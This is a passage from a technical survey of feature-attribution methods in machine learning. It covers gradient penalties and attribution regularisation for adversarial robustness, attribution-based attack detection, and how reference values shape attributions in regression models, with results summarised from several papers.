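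Quintin is more hopeful about the fact that training can change how well an attribution describes a model. A developer could train the model to fit its attributions, for instance by requiring that changes to low-scoring parts of the input have little effect on the output. This would rule out many wrong attributions but would not guarantee correct ones. The results of Ying and colleagues offer limited support for this idea. Most of their guided models had no better fidelity than unguided ones, and the exception was trained with sufficiency and uncertainty, neither of which uses attributions.

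The hospital that penalises its network for relying on the marker therefore needs a test that was not part of the training objective. The penalty trains the network so that its heatmaps highlight the lungs instead of the corner, and such heatmaps could appear even if the network still uses the marker. Pasting the marker onto the X-rays of healthy patients is a more informative test. If the network then diagnoses pneumonia, it still relies on the marker.

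## Do attributions help against adversarial inputs?

Ignoring a shortcut doesn't protect a network from adversarial inputs. Attributions could help if training made them smaller or more stable, or if a detector used them to recognise an attack.

### Stable predictions and stable attributions

Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, distinguish two kinds of robustness. A network has prediction robustness at an input $x$ if its label stays the same for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. It has attribution robustness if the attribution changes little over the same distance, which means that

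$$\lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x) \rVert \le \kappa\, \lVert x' - x \rVert$$

for every such $x'$, with a small $\kappa$.

A linear classifier's predictions can be fragile even when its attributions are stable. Suppose a classifier adds up 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, using weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and answers "sick" if the score is positive and "healthy" otherwise. One image scores 0.8. An attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each of the others by 0.01. Nobody would notice the change, but the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.2, and the answer becomes "healthy". Attributions computed as input gradients stay the same because they are the classifier's weights.

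Conversely, a small change in the input can completely change the attribution while the prediction stays safe. For example, with the score $\max(x_1, x_2)$ and a threshold of 0, both the input gradient and Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) give all the credit to $x_1$ at (1.00, 0.99) and to $x_2$ at (0.99, 1.00). The score is 1 at both points, far above the threshold.

For complete attributions with a fixed reference value, there is a link between the two. Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, point out that the score cannot change by more than the attributions do in total:

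$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \sum_i |\phi_i(x) - \phi_i(x')|$$

This rule holds for the linear classifier. The attack changes its Integrated Gradients by only 0.0001 at each pixel, but 10,000 such changes add up to 1. A heatmap would look the same before and after the attack. Researchers usually measure attribution robustness by how many of the top-scoring features stay the same, and this measure can also miss many tiny changes that push the score in one direction.

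### Why small gradients limit an attack

Let $\ell(x)$ be the prediction loss for an input with its correct label. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i \delta_i\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}.$$

If the attacker can change each feature by at most $\epsilon$, the most damaging choice is to move every feature by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. This gives

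$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

The fast gradient sign method, the simplest common attack, shifts each input feature by a small fixed amount in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. Training that shrinks the input gradients of the loss therefore limits how much the attack can increase the loss, as long as the loss is approximately linear over shifts of that size.

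Relying on the gradient can fail badly, because it describes the function only near $x$. Suppose the loss is flat from $x = 0$ to $x = 0.005$, where a ReLU unit switches on and the slope becomes 1,000. The gradient at 0 is zero, but increasing $x$ from 0 to 0.01 raises the loss by 5.

A guarantee needs a limit on how fast the gradient itself changes. If it changes by at most $\kappa$ per unit of distance, then for any perturbation of length at most $\epsilon$,

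$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\lVert\nabla \ell(x)\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\kappa\epsilon^2.$$

The last term grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so curvature matters more for larger perturbations. The condition on $\kappa$ is also the definition of attribution robustness, applied to the loss's input gradient. Gradients that are both small and stable therefore protect a prediction, but neither property is enough alone. For example, the linear classifier's score has perfectly stable gradients that are too large, while the loss with the ReLU unit has a gradient that is zero at the input but unstable.

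### Penalising the gradient at every pixel

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea by adding the squared input gradients of the loss to the training objective:

$$\min_\theta\; \ell(x) + \lambda\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right)^2$$

This resembles the penalty on features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant, except that it applies to every pixel and needs no annotator.

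The experiments used small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in various typefaces. One alternative was adversarial training, which attacks the training images and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The other was defensive distillation, which trains a network and then trains a second one on the first one's output probabilities.

The gradient penalty worked well against transferred attacks, in which the attacker designs the perturbation on a different network. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better against perturbations no larger than those used in training, but the penalty was generally better against larger ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the penalised networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network, and they chose $\lambda$ by the network's accuracy against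 transferred attacks. Their conclusion that the penalty protects at least as well as adversarial training therefore applies mainly to attackers who cannot inspect the network. On house numbers, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best protection against white-box attacks.

Small gradients can make a network look safer than it is, as happened with distillation. The distilled networks were so confident that the gradients of their loss vanished. The fast gradient sign method therefore failed on the digits and letters, because it left the images unchanged. But perturbations designed on other networks fooled the distilled networks as easily as undefended ones, and sometimes more easily.

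Attacks on the penalised networks also produced more meaningful changes. In a pilot study, 11 people judged altered digits without knowing the original labels. They chose the attacker's target as the most plausible label for 16.4% of the handwritten digits altered to fool a penalised network, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. To fool the penalised network, the attack often had to make a 0 look like another digit. But the study was very small, and the result on a broader measure, whether the network's mistakes seemed reasonable, fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08 on the two datasets).

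The penalty later worked on a much harder task. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with the objective

$$0.8\,\ell(x) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sum_i\left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 4/255, or four steps on the usual brightness scale, and $\sigma$ converts it to the units the network uses. Apart from the factor of 1.2, the second term is the first-order estimate of how much an attack raises the loss. They tested the networks with AutoAttack, a standard set of white-box and black-box attacks. (In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the network's parameters.)

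| Training | Unaltered images | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% | 2.94 |

The penalty achieves 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in 63% of the time, without training on attacked images. The gap between the two methods grows with the size of the attack, as expected from the first-order argument, but it stayed below ten points for attacks up to 32/255. Both methods lower accuracy on unaltered images by about seven points.

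Earlier gradient penalties had done poorly on ImageNet, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to ReLU units. They trained two copies of a convolutional network with a gradient penalty, one with ReLU units and one with smooth units instead. The smooth copy was about as accurate and robust as it was under adversarial training. The ReLU copy's accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply, and its robustness barely improved. This fits the problem with second derivatives in ReLU networks described earlier.

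These penalties use attributions only in a weak sense, because they make the gradients small regardless of which pixels have the largest ones. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried an objective that rewards gradients lying along the visible edges in the image, without directly penalising their size. They report that this too made the network significantly more robust. The edges come from a simple calculation, so this objective also needs no human annotation.

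### Robust attribution regularisation

An objective can also target the stability of the attribution directly. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, a different team from the Chen and colleagues who trained networks on partly hidden photographs, apply Integrated Gradients to the loss. The path runs from the original input $x$ to a perturbed input $x'$, so each score says how much one feature contributed to the change in the loss. Training minimises

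$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{x'} s\big(\mathrm{IG}(x, x')\big),$$

where $x'$ ranges over all inputs within $\epsilon$ of $x$, and $s$ measures the size of the attribution.

The choice of $s$ connects this objective to older ones. Suppose $s$ adds up the scores and $\lambda$ = 1. By completeness, the sum is $\ell(x') - \ell(x)$, so the objective becomes

$$\ell(x) + \max_{x'}\big[\ell(x') - \ell(x)\big] = \max_{x'} \ell(x'),$$

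which is the usual objective of adversarial training. If $s$ instead adds up the absolute values and the program approximates the path with a single gradient at $x$, the maximum is $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial\ell/\partial x_i|$, which is the gradient penalty.

A plain sum allows scores to cancel. If a perturbation adds 5 to the loss through one pixel and subtracts 5 through another, the sum is zero, although the network's use of both pixels has changed. Chen and colleagues therefore use absolute values. Their first version, IG-NORM, minimises

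$$\ell(x) + \lambda\max_{x'} \sum_i|\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')|.$$

The second, IG-SUM-NORM, adds the absolute values to adversarial training:

$$\max_{x'}\Big[\ell(x') + \beta\sum_i|\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')|\Big]$$

The sum of absolute values is never smaller than the change in the loss, so both versions should also protect predictions. For linear classifiers, Chen and colleagues prove that the penalty on absolute values with $\lambda$ = 1 is identical to adversarial training. This is consistent with the linear example above. Its gradients stay fixed under attack, but the penalty measures contributions to the change in the loss, which are large.

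At each training step, the program searches for the perturbation that maximizes the inner term, then updates the network on it. The experiments used images of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and flowers. To test attribution robustness, Chen and colleagues attacked the attributions of correctly classified images without changing the predictions. The overlap is the share of the most important pixels that were still among the most important after the attack.

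| Dataset | Measure | Labels only | Adversarial training | IG-NORM | IG-SUM-NORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Accuracy, unaltered | 99.2% | 98.4% | 98.7% | 98.3% |
| | Accuracy, attacked | 0.0% | 92.5% | 81.4% | 88.2% |
| | Attribution overlap | 46.6% | 62.6% | 71.4% | 72.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy, unaltered | 90.9% | 85.7% | 85.1% | 85.4% |
| | Accuracy, attacked | 0.0% | 73.0% | 66.0% | 70.3% |
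| | Attribution overlap | 39.0% | 46.1% | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| GTSRB | Accuracy, unaltered | 98.6% | 97.6% | 97.0% | 95.7% |
| | Accuracy, attacked | 21.1% | 83.2% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| | Attribution overlap | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| Flowers | Accuracy, unaltered | 86.8% | 83.8% | 85.3% | 82.4% |
| | Accuracy, attacked | 0.0% | 41.9% | 24.3% | 47.1% |
| | Attribution overlap | 8.1% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 66.3% |

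Both versions make predictions far more robust than training on labels alone, and both give more stable attributions than adversarial training. But adversarial training protects predictions better on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, flowers, IG-SUM-NORM does better, but the evidence is thin. The percentages fit a test set of 136 photographs, which would make its lead only seven photographs. IG-NORM's results on flowers show that more stable attributions don't guarantee more robust predictions. Its attributions are more stable than those from adversarial training, but it classifies far fewer attacked photographs correctly.

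The method may be capable of better results, because the attribution term was still 10 to 20 times as large as the ordinary loss when training on MNIST stopped. Chen and colleagues suspect that the second derivatives make training unstable, particularly in deep networks.

They also argue that "a model with brittle attribution can never be trusted". The example with $\max(x_1, x_2)$ suggests that this is too strong, since the function's attribution is brittle only because two features are almost tied. A stable attribution also doesn't mean that a model deserves trust. A network that always relies on the hospital's marker could have very stable attributions, because a faint perturbation doesn't hide the marker.

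### Aligning gradients with the image

Singh and colleagues stabilise attributions by making them resemble the image. Let $g(x)$ be the input gradient of the correct class's score. If $g$ is close to the image itself for every small perturbation, it can't move far, because the image hardly moves. The triangle inequality gives

$$\max_\delta\lVert g(x+\delta) - g(x)\rVert \le 2\max_\delta\lVert g(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\rVert + \epsilon.$$

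Their method, attributional robustness training (ART), reduces the right-hand side indirectly. With $d$ for the cosine distance between a gradient and the image, and $g'$ for the gradient of the highest-scoring wrong class, the explanation loss is

$$L_{\text{attr}} = \log\Big(1 + \exp\big(d(g, x) - d(g', x)\big)\Big).$$

The explanation loss is small when the correct class's gradient resembles the image more than the wrong class's does. Each training step first perturbs the image to make this loss as large as possible, then trains the network on the perturbed image with both the prediction loss and the explanation loss. To compute the explanation loss, the step temporarily replaces ReLU units with smooth ones.

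| Dataset | Attacked accuracy, adversarial training | Attacked accuracy, ART | Overlap, labels only | Overlap, adversarial training | Overlap, ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 44.1% | 37.6% | 40.3% | 69.0% | 92.9% |
| House numbers | 50.1% | 43.6% | 60.4% | 39.7% | 61.4% |
| GTSRB | 87.5% | 84.7% | 68.7% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 33.1% | 38.2% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

ART makes predictions much more robust than training on labels alone. Networks trained only on labels got 19.9% of attacked traffic signs right and none of the other attacked images. ART is still less accurate on attacked images than adversarial training on all four datasets, by 37 points on flowers. Part of its benefit may come from training on perturbed images, since the prediction loss uses them too.

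The comparison also weakens the case for robust attribution regularisation. Singh and colleagues' adversarial baselines had more stable attributions than Chen and colleagues had reported for their own methods, with 86% overlap against at most 75% on traffic signs, and 81% against 66% on flowers. The ordinary networks also differed between the two studies, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a better-trained baseline could have reversed the original ranking. On house numbers, however, adversarial training made the top pixels less stable than training on labels alone did.

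Overlap can also be high simply because the attribution largely copies the image, which itself barely changes. Such an attribution would be stable whatever evidence the network uses, so a separate test of fidelity is needed before treating stability as a sign of a better explanation.

### Flatter minima without a penalty

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, get more stable attributions by training with larger steps. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies its distance from the minimum by $1 - \eta h$ at every step. If $h$ exceeds $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum and ends up farther from it than before. Training can therefore settle in minima with a curvature of up to 200 when the step size is 0.01, but only in those below 20 when it is 0.1. Larger steps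 lead to flatter minima, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less.

Flatness in the parameters tends to carry over to the inputs. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights, so a small change to the weights can have the same effect on the next layer as a small change to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues turn this into a result about average curvature, which assumes, among other things, that training is close to convergence and that larger steps don't weaken the link between the two kinds of flatness. They checked the second assumption on a small network trained on digits.

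Sensitivity here is the largest change an attack could make to the direction of the attribution, on a scale from 0 to about 2. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, larger steps lowered the average sensitivity of a convolutional network's input gradients from 0.61 to 0.10 and raised its accuracy from 77% to 83%. An explicit gradient penalty gave almost the same results (0.11 and 84%) but took about four times as long. Adversarial training gave a sensitivity of 0.21 and an accuracy of 78%.

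The baseline was probably weak. Its step size had to be small enough for every competing method to train, and the six-point gain in accuracy suggests that step size was too small for ordinary training. A developer who tunes the step size for accuracy may already get much of the benefit.

The gain often didn't extend to attributions based on a transformer's attention weights. With larger steps, the sensitivity of a vision transformer's average attention map rose from 0.03 to 0.11. Standard attention weights must add up to 1, and larger steps concentrate them on fewer parts of the image, so an attack can move a lot of weight at once. When the weights didn't have to add up to 1, larger steps stabilised these maps too, but only with certain activation functions.

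It is unclear whether predictions also became more robust, because the accuracies in this comparison are for unaltered images. Flatter functions should be harder to attack, according to the bound on the loss above, but measuring how much harder would require testing the networks against an attack such as AutoAttack.

### Why robust networks have clearer attributions

Training a network to withstand attacks also makes its attributions clearer, even though the training doesn't use attributions. The input gradients of an ordinary image classifier look like noise, while those of a robust one trace the outlines of objects and are much smaller. For the vision transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues studied, the sum of the absolute input gradients averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training.

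Wang and colleagues explain the clarity in terms of the decision boundary, the surface on which two classes have equal scores. For a linear classifier, this surface is flat and the input gradient is perpendicular to it. The gradient therefore gives the direction of the smallest change to the input that changes the decision, and its largest entries belong to the features that matter most to that change.

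A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its decision boundary is made of flat segments that meet at angles. The gradient at $x$ depends only on the piece that contains $x$. If the nearest boundary segment lies in another piece, the gradient may point across the extension of some other segment, where the network has no boundary, which makes the attribution look like noise.

Stable gradients prevent this. Let $x'$ be the nearest point on the boundary and $n$ the gradient there, which points straight across it. If the network has attribution robustness over that distance, the definition gives

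$$\lVert n - \phi(x)\rVert \le \kappa\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

The gradient at the input is then close to the gradient at the boundary. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues found that the two gradients differed by an average of 8.48 for an ordinary network and by 0.41 to 2.25 for three robust ones. Part of this drop may only reflect the smaller gradients of robust networks, since the measure depends on the gradients' length as well as their direction.

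The account explains why robust networks' gradients should have higher fidelity near the boundary, but higher fidelity doesn't guarantee higher plausibility. Wang and colleagues compared the maps with boxes drawn around the objects. Closer agreement with the boundary correlated with better placement on two of their four measures (0.40 and 0.46), but barely or not at all on the others (0.07 and −0.19). Another explanation, compatible with the first, is one they attribute to Ilyas and colleagues: ordinary networks use patterns that predict the label but that an imperceptible change can reverse. Adversarial training makes those patterns useless, leaving evidence that people can see.

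Clear attributions are also possible without retraining. Wang and colleagues compute Integrated Gradients from the nearest point on the decision boundary instead of a black image, so that the path stays close to the input. Finding that point exactly is infeasible for large networks, so they run several adversarial attacks and use the closest successful one. This sharpened the attribution maps of ordinary networks but did not make their predictions more robust.

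### Detecting attacks by masking important pixels

Instead of training a more robust network, a developer can try to recognise attacks as they arrive. Jha, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples*, start from the idea that an attack succeeds through a small number of pixels with very high attributions. Their detector works in three steps:

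1. It computes Integrated Gradients for the predicted class.
2. It blacks out the pixels with the highest positive scores.
3. It classifies the masked image and raises an alarm if the label has changed.

On handwritten digits, masking the top 20% of attributions changed the labels of 19% of ordinary images and 53% to 72% of attacked ones, depending on the attack. On ImageNet, masking only 0.4% of the pixels changed the labels of 33% of ordinary images and 71% to 97% of attacked ones. The detector did best against adversarial patches, conspicuous stickers that an attacker could print and place in a scene. It caught 98% to 99.7% of the successful patches because most of the high-scoring pixels lay inside them.

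The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice. If one in every 1,000 images is an attack, the ImageNet detector would raise about 330 false alarms for each attack.

It is also unclear how much of the detector's success comes from the attributions. Some attacks search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so the altered image ends up just across the decision boundary, where almost any further change might push it back. On ImageNet, the detector worked best against two attacks of this type. Masking the same number of random pixels would show whether the choice of pixels matters.

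Jha and colleagues used existing attacks, which were designed to fool only the classifier, not the detector. They acknowledge that an attacker can target the classifier and the attribution separately, but expected that defeating both at once would be harder. An adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works, would look for a perturbation that produces the wrong label both before and after masking. Singh and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have defeated many defences that had looked effective. Attackers can also change a prediction while leaving its attribution almost unchanged. The reported detection rates therefore apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. Even the results on patches may not hold against an adaptive attacker, because a patch covers far more than 0.4% of the image, and the attacker could design it to work without its most important pixels.

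## How does attribution differ between classification and regression?

The attack detector of Jha and colleagues raises an alarm when masking part of an image changes the predicted label. A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a price or a temperature, instead of a label, so masking part of its input changes the output by some amount, and someone must decide whether that amount matters. Attribution formulas work for any numerical output, but researchers developed most of them with classifiers in mind, and some common ways of interpreting them don't apply to regression.

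### A reference value chosen by the user

*Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner et al., 2021) argues that classification and regression differ in the reference value against which an attribution explains the output. People usually ask why a classifier answered "cat" rather than "not cat". The decision boundary separates those answers, so the score at the boundary is the natural reference value. A regression output has no such boundary. If a model values an item at 1,200 dollars, a user may ask why it is worth anything at all, or why it is worth more than its usual 1,000 dollars. The paper concludes that users must state the reference value as part of their question.

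Their example is an auction in which the highest bid sets the price. One bidder offers 1,100 and the other 900. Against a reference value of 0, both deserve credit, because either bid alone would have produced a sale. The Shapley calculation gives the first bidder 650 and the second 450. If the seller would have refused anything below 1,000, the amount to explain is the 100 above that minimum. The first bidder then gets all of it, because the second bid was below the minimum.

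Completeness matters more in regression because it keeps the attributions in the output's unit, such as euros or degrees. A classifier's score usually has no unit that means anything to its users, who mostly look at which features rank highest. But completeness is not sufficient, because anyone can rescale scores until they have the right sum. Letzgus and colleagues warn that the rescaled scores are unlikely to show what each feature contributed.

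Data preparation can also remove the original unit from an attribution. If a model predicts the logarithm of a price, an attribution of 0.1 means an increase of about 10.5% rather than an amount in euros. Letzgus and colleagues therefore advise developers to predict in the original unit, or to train on standardised values and then convert the model back. Islam, Weber and colleagues, in *Privacy-preserving ground-truth data for evaluating additive feature attribution in regression models*, object similarly that LIME standardises the features before fitting its linear model, which loses the original proportions between their values.

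A developer who tries to avoid these problems by explaining a classifier that decides whether the price $P$ exceeds 1,000 could get attributions that add up to the wrong amount of money. Many functions cross that threshold at the same place. For example, $P^2/1000$ exceeds 1,000 exactly when $P$ does, so the two give identical decisions. But at a price of 1,100, $P$ is 100 above the threshold and $P^2/1000$ is 210 above it, so attributions of the two functions would add up to different amounts.

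### How the reference changes signs and ranks

Suppose a model prices a house at 2 per square metre plus 10 per room, in thousands of euros. A house of 100 square metres with 4 rooms costs 240. In a linear model, each feature contributes its weight times its distance from the reference input:

| Reference input | Reference value | Area | Rooms | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m², 0 rooms | 0 | +200 | +40 | 240 |
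| Average house: 105 m², 2 rooms | 230 | −10 | +20 | 10 |
| Another house: 95 m², 4 rooms | 230 | +10 | 0 | 10 |

Area contributes five times as much as rooms when the baseline is zero. When the baseline is the average house, rooms contribute more, and area has a negative score because this house is slightly smaller than average. The last row shows that a reference value alone does not determine the attribution, since many houses cost 230 and each gives different scores with the same sum.

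Any method that drops or penalises features by rank or sign therefore depends on the reference too. Hiding the least important feature means hiding the rooms when the reference is zero, but the area when the reference is the average house. Apicella and colleagues masked every pixel without a positive score. The same rule would keep both features with the zero reference but discard the area with the average house, although the price clearly depends on area.

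The reference also affects an explanation loss. If a developer penalises the squared attribution of a feature with weight $w$, mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average penalty against a reference input $x'$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w^2(x - x')^2\big] = w^2\big(\sigma^2 + (\mu - x')^2\big).$$

With a mean area of 105 square metres and a standard deviation of 30, the factor in brackets is 11,925 when the reference is zero and 900 when it is the average. The same λ therefore penalises the weight on area 13 times as strongly when the reference is zero. Input gradients need no reference, so they avoid this problem, but their size depends on the unit of the feature. The slope for area is 2 per square metre but only about 0.19 per square foot.

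Some methods fix the reference instead of letting the user choose it. Multiplying the input gradient by the input, for example, implies a reference of zero and gives 200 and 40 for this house. Developers routinely standardise the features first, so that zero means "average". The same method then compares the house with an average one and gives −10 and +20.

### Building a reference value into a network

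To explain a prediction relative to a chosen value $\tilde y$, a user can apply an attribution method to $g(x) = f(x) - \tilde y$. SHAP and Integrated Gradients then need a reference input at which $g$ is zero, and there may be many, as in the house example. Letzgus and colleagues discuss choosing one, which may bias the result, or averaging over several, which takes more computation. The user can instead explain $\max(0, g(x))$. If $f$ is zero at the original reference input, so is this function, and the user can keep that input. This works only when $\tilde y$ lies between zero and the prediction.

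Relevance propagation doesn't need a reference input, but subtracting $\tilde y$ changes only the constant term in the network's last layer. The method doesn't explain such constants, so the attributions stay essentially the same. Letzgus and colleagues propose two remedies.

Retraining fits a second network $\hat g$ to the shifted output, using only examples whose predictions lie in a chosen range around the reference value:

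$$\min_\theta \sum_n \big(\hat g_\theta(x_n) - (f(x_n) - \tilde y)\big)^2$$

The new network could fit these targets by adjusting only its last constant term, which would leave the attributions unchanged. The developer therefore freezes that term, so that the rest of the network has to represent the difference from $\tilde y$. But the new network may reach the same predictions as the original in a different way. Letzgus and colleagues warn that it may acquire a shortcut the original lacked, or lose one the original had and thereby hide the fault.

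Restructuring keeps the original function exactly. It requires a network that ends in a layer of ReLU units followed by a linear layer. The program subtracts a reference activation $\tilde a_j$ from the activation $a_j$ of each unit:

$$f(x) - \tilde y = \sum_j (a_j - \tilde a_j)\,w_j + b, \qquad \tilde a_j = \max(0,\, a_j - t)$$

It picks the single value of $t$ at which the subtracted activations account for $\tilde y$. Units with large activations lose most of their activation, while those below $t$ lose nothing. This shifts the explanation from coarse effects to fine ones.

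In the auction, a small network can compute the price, which is the highest bid, as half the sum of the bids plus half the difference between them. The activations are 2,000 for the sum and 200 for the difference, so the price is 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. With a reference value of 1,000, $t$ is 100 and each unit keeps an activation of 100. This raises the difference's share of the amount to be explained from 100 out of 1,100 to 50 out of 100. The last step replaces each shifted unit with three ordinary ReLU units that together give the same output, so that relevance propagation can handle them.

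Letzgus and colleagues compared the results with Shapley values on five small datasets. On their scale, an error of 1 is as bad as a random attribution with the right sum. Averaged over the datasets and three reference values, the error was 0.28 for restructuring, 0.30 for retraining and 0.35 for scaling the original attributions to the new total. Scaling did only slightly worse, which is surprising because it cannot change the ranking of the features. In the house example, it would give area 8.3 and rooms 1.7, instead of −10 and +20. The gap may be small because the test used the clipped function $\max(0, g(x))$ and kept the original reference input.

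A nearby reference value can make explanations more specific. Letzgus and colleagues restructured a network that estimates age from photographs. For a 96-year-old, attributions were high across the whole face with a reference of 10 years, but mainly around the eyes with a reference of 80 years. They picked three faces to illustrate the method, so the results don't show how often a nearby reference helps.

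The researchers applied retraining to SchNet, a network that predicts how much energy it takes to separate a molecule into atoms. When predictions were explained relative to zero, the attributions assigned most of the energy to the atoms themselves. When they were explained relative to a typical value for molecules with only single bonds, double bonds and rings stood out, as a chemist would expect. The original and retrained networks had similar average errors on ordinary molecules, 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers stretched one bond in a molecule, the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the retrained one predicted 2.46. The two networks therefore compute different functions, so a clearer explanation of the retrained network does not necessarily describe the original.

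In *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, Letzgus (2024) later extended both remedies into a framework called XpertAI and applied attributions with chosen reference values to wind turbine monitoring.

### Four explanations of one global temperature

In one realistic case from climate research, several references make sense. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) used 80 simulations from one climate model, which have the same greenhouse gases and other outside influences but differ in their natural variation. A neural network received a map of one simulated year and predicted the global temperature averaged over all 80 simulations, so it had to separate lasting warming from temporary variations such as El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. Its average error on test simulations was about 0.07 °C.

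For one simulated map of 2022, the network predicted 15.4 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction against four reference maps.

| Reference map | Output for that map | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Tropics and mid-latitudes, part of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
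| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With a baseline of zero, the attribution map shows why the network's estimate for 2022 differs from its estimate for a frozen Earth, a comparison few climate researchers need. A frozen Earth is also unlike anything in the training data. With the 1850–1880 baseline, the map shows which regions made the network's estimate for 2022 higher than its estimate for the nineteenth century. The Himalayas are prominent in this map but not in the one with the zero baseline.

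Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP for neural networks gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. The choice of reference mattered much more than the choice between these two methods, perhaps because the network was small and nearly linear. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore advise using the same reference for every method when comparing them.

Some attributions also suggest how the network separates warming from natural variation. The reference map for 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern, yet that part of the Pacific received little attribution. The Arctic and Antarctic also received little attribution for the rise since 1850–1880, although they had warmed a lot. Mamalakis and colleagues suspect that temperatures there vary too much from year to year to be reliable evidence. These interpretations are plausible, but the researchers had no independent record of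 what the network should use.

### Testing attributions against known physics

*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) obtained such a record from the Lorenz-63 system, a simplified three-variable model of convection with known equations. The system's state circles one of two lobes and occasionally crosses to the other. The system is chaotic, so near the crossing a tiny change in the starting state can decide which lobe comes next.

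They trained a network to predict the state a short time ahead, which it did almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.9999). Then they used the equations, without the network, to calculate how fast each predicted variable changes with each starting variable. These slopes form a matrix, $J$, which is the physical counterpart of the input gradient. Multiplying its entries by the starting values gives a counterpart of gradient times input, and averaging them along a path from a reference state gives a counterpart of Integrated Gradients.

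The methods fell into three groups: input gradients, methods with a built-in reference, and Integrated Gradients together with SHAP. Each group agreed best with its own physical counterpart. In the comparison of sizes, the correlation was usually 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching counterpart and 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one.

The signs of the scores also affected the correlation between methods. Scores from input gradients and from methods with a built-in reference were practically uncorrelated (−0.08 to 0.02), but the correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when the researchers ignored the signs. One form of relevance propagation, which passes back only positive contributions, differed noticeably from the other methods in its group. Its rule suits a classifier whose user wants the evidence for a class, but in regression it leaves out whatever lowered the prediction.

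The attributions agreed least with the physics on the lobes, where the forecasts were best. Higgs and colleagues explain that errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well even if its slopes are wrong. Near the crossing, forecasting is harder and good forecasts depend more on correct slopes. Part of the pattern may come from the measure, which compares the directions of the two sets of scores. An error of a given size changes the direction less where the true slopes are large, as they are near the crossing. The link between forecast error and this geometry was weak (a correlation of 0.23), and the study covers one network and three variables.

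Even so, the result is a reason not to treat low prediction error as evidence that a regression model has learned the right relationships. Physical slopes could also be targets for an explanation loss, much as the stress field was for crack tips, but Higgs and colleagues used them only to evaluate a trained network.

### Deletion tests when the output can move either way

Most systems have no exact equations to compare attributions with, so researchers use deletion tests instead. For a classifier, they take a rapid drop in the predicted class's score as a sign that the attributions are faithful.

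*BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), which presents a benchmark of attribution methods, points out that this reasoning fails in regression, because removing an important feature can move the output up or down. For example, we can replace the features of the house priced at 240 with those of the average house, starting with the highest attribution. Replacing the rooms lowers the price to 220, and then replacing the area raises it to 230. A test that rewards falling outputs would count the second step against the attribution, although the area's score of −10 predicted it exactly.

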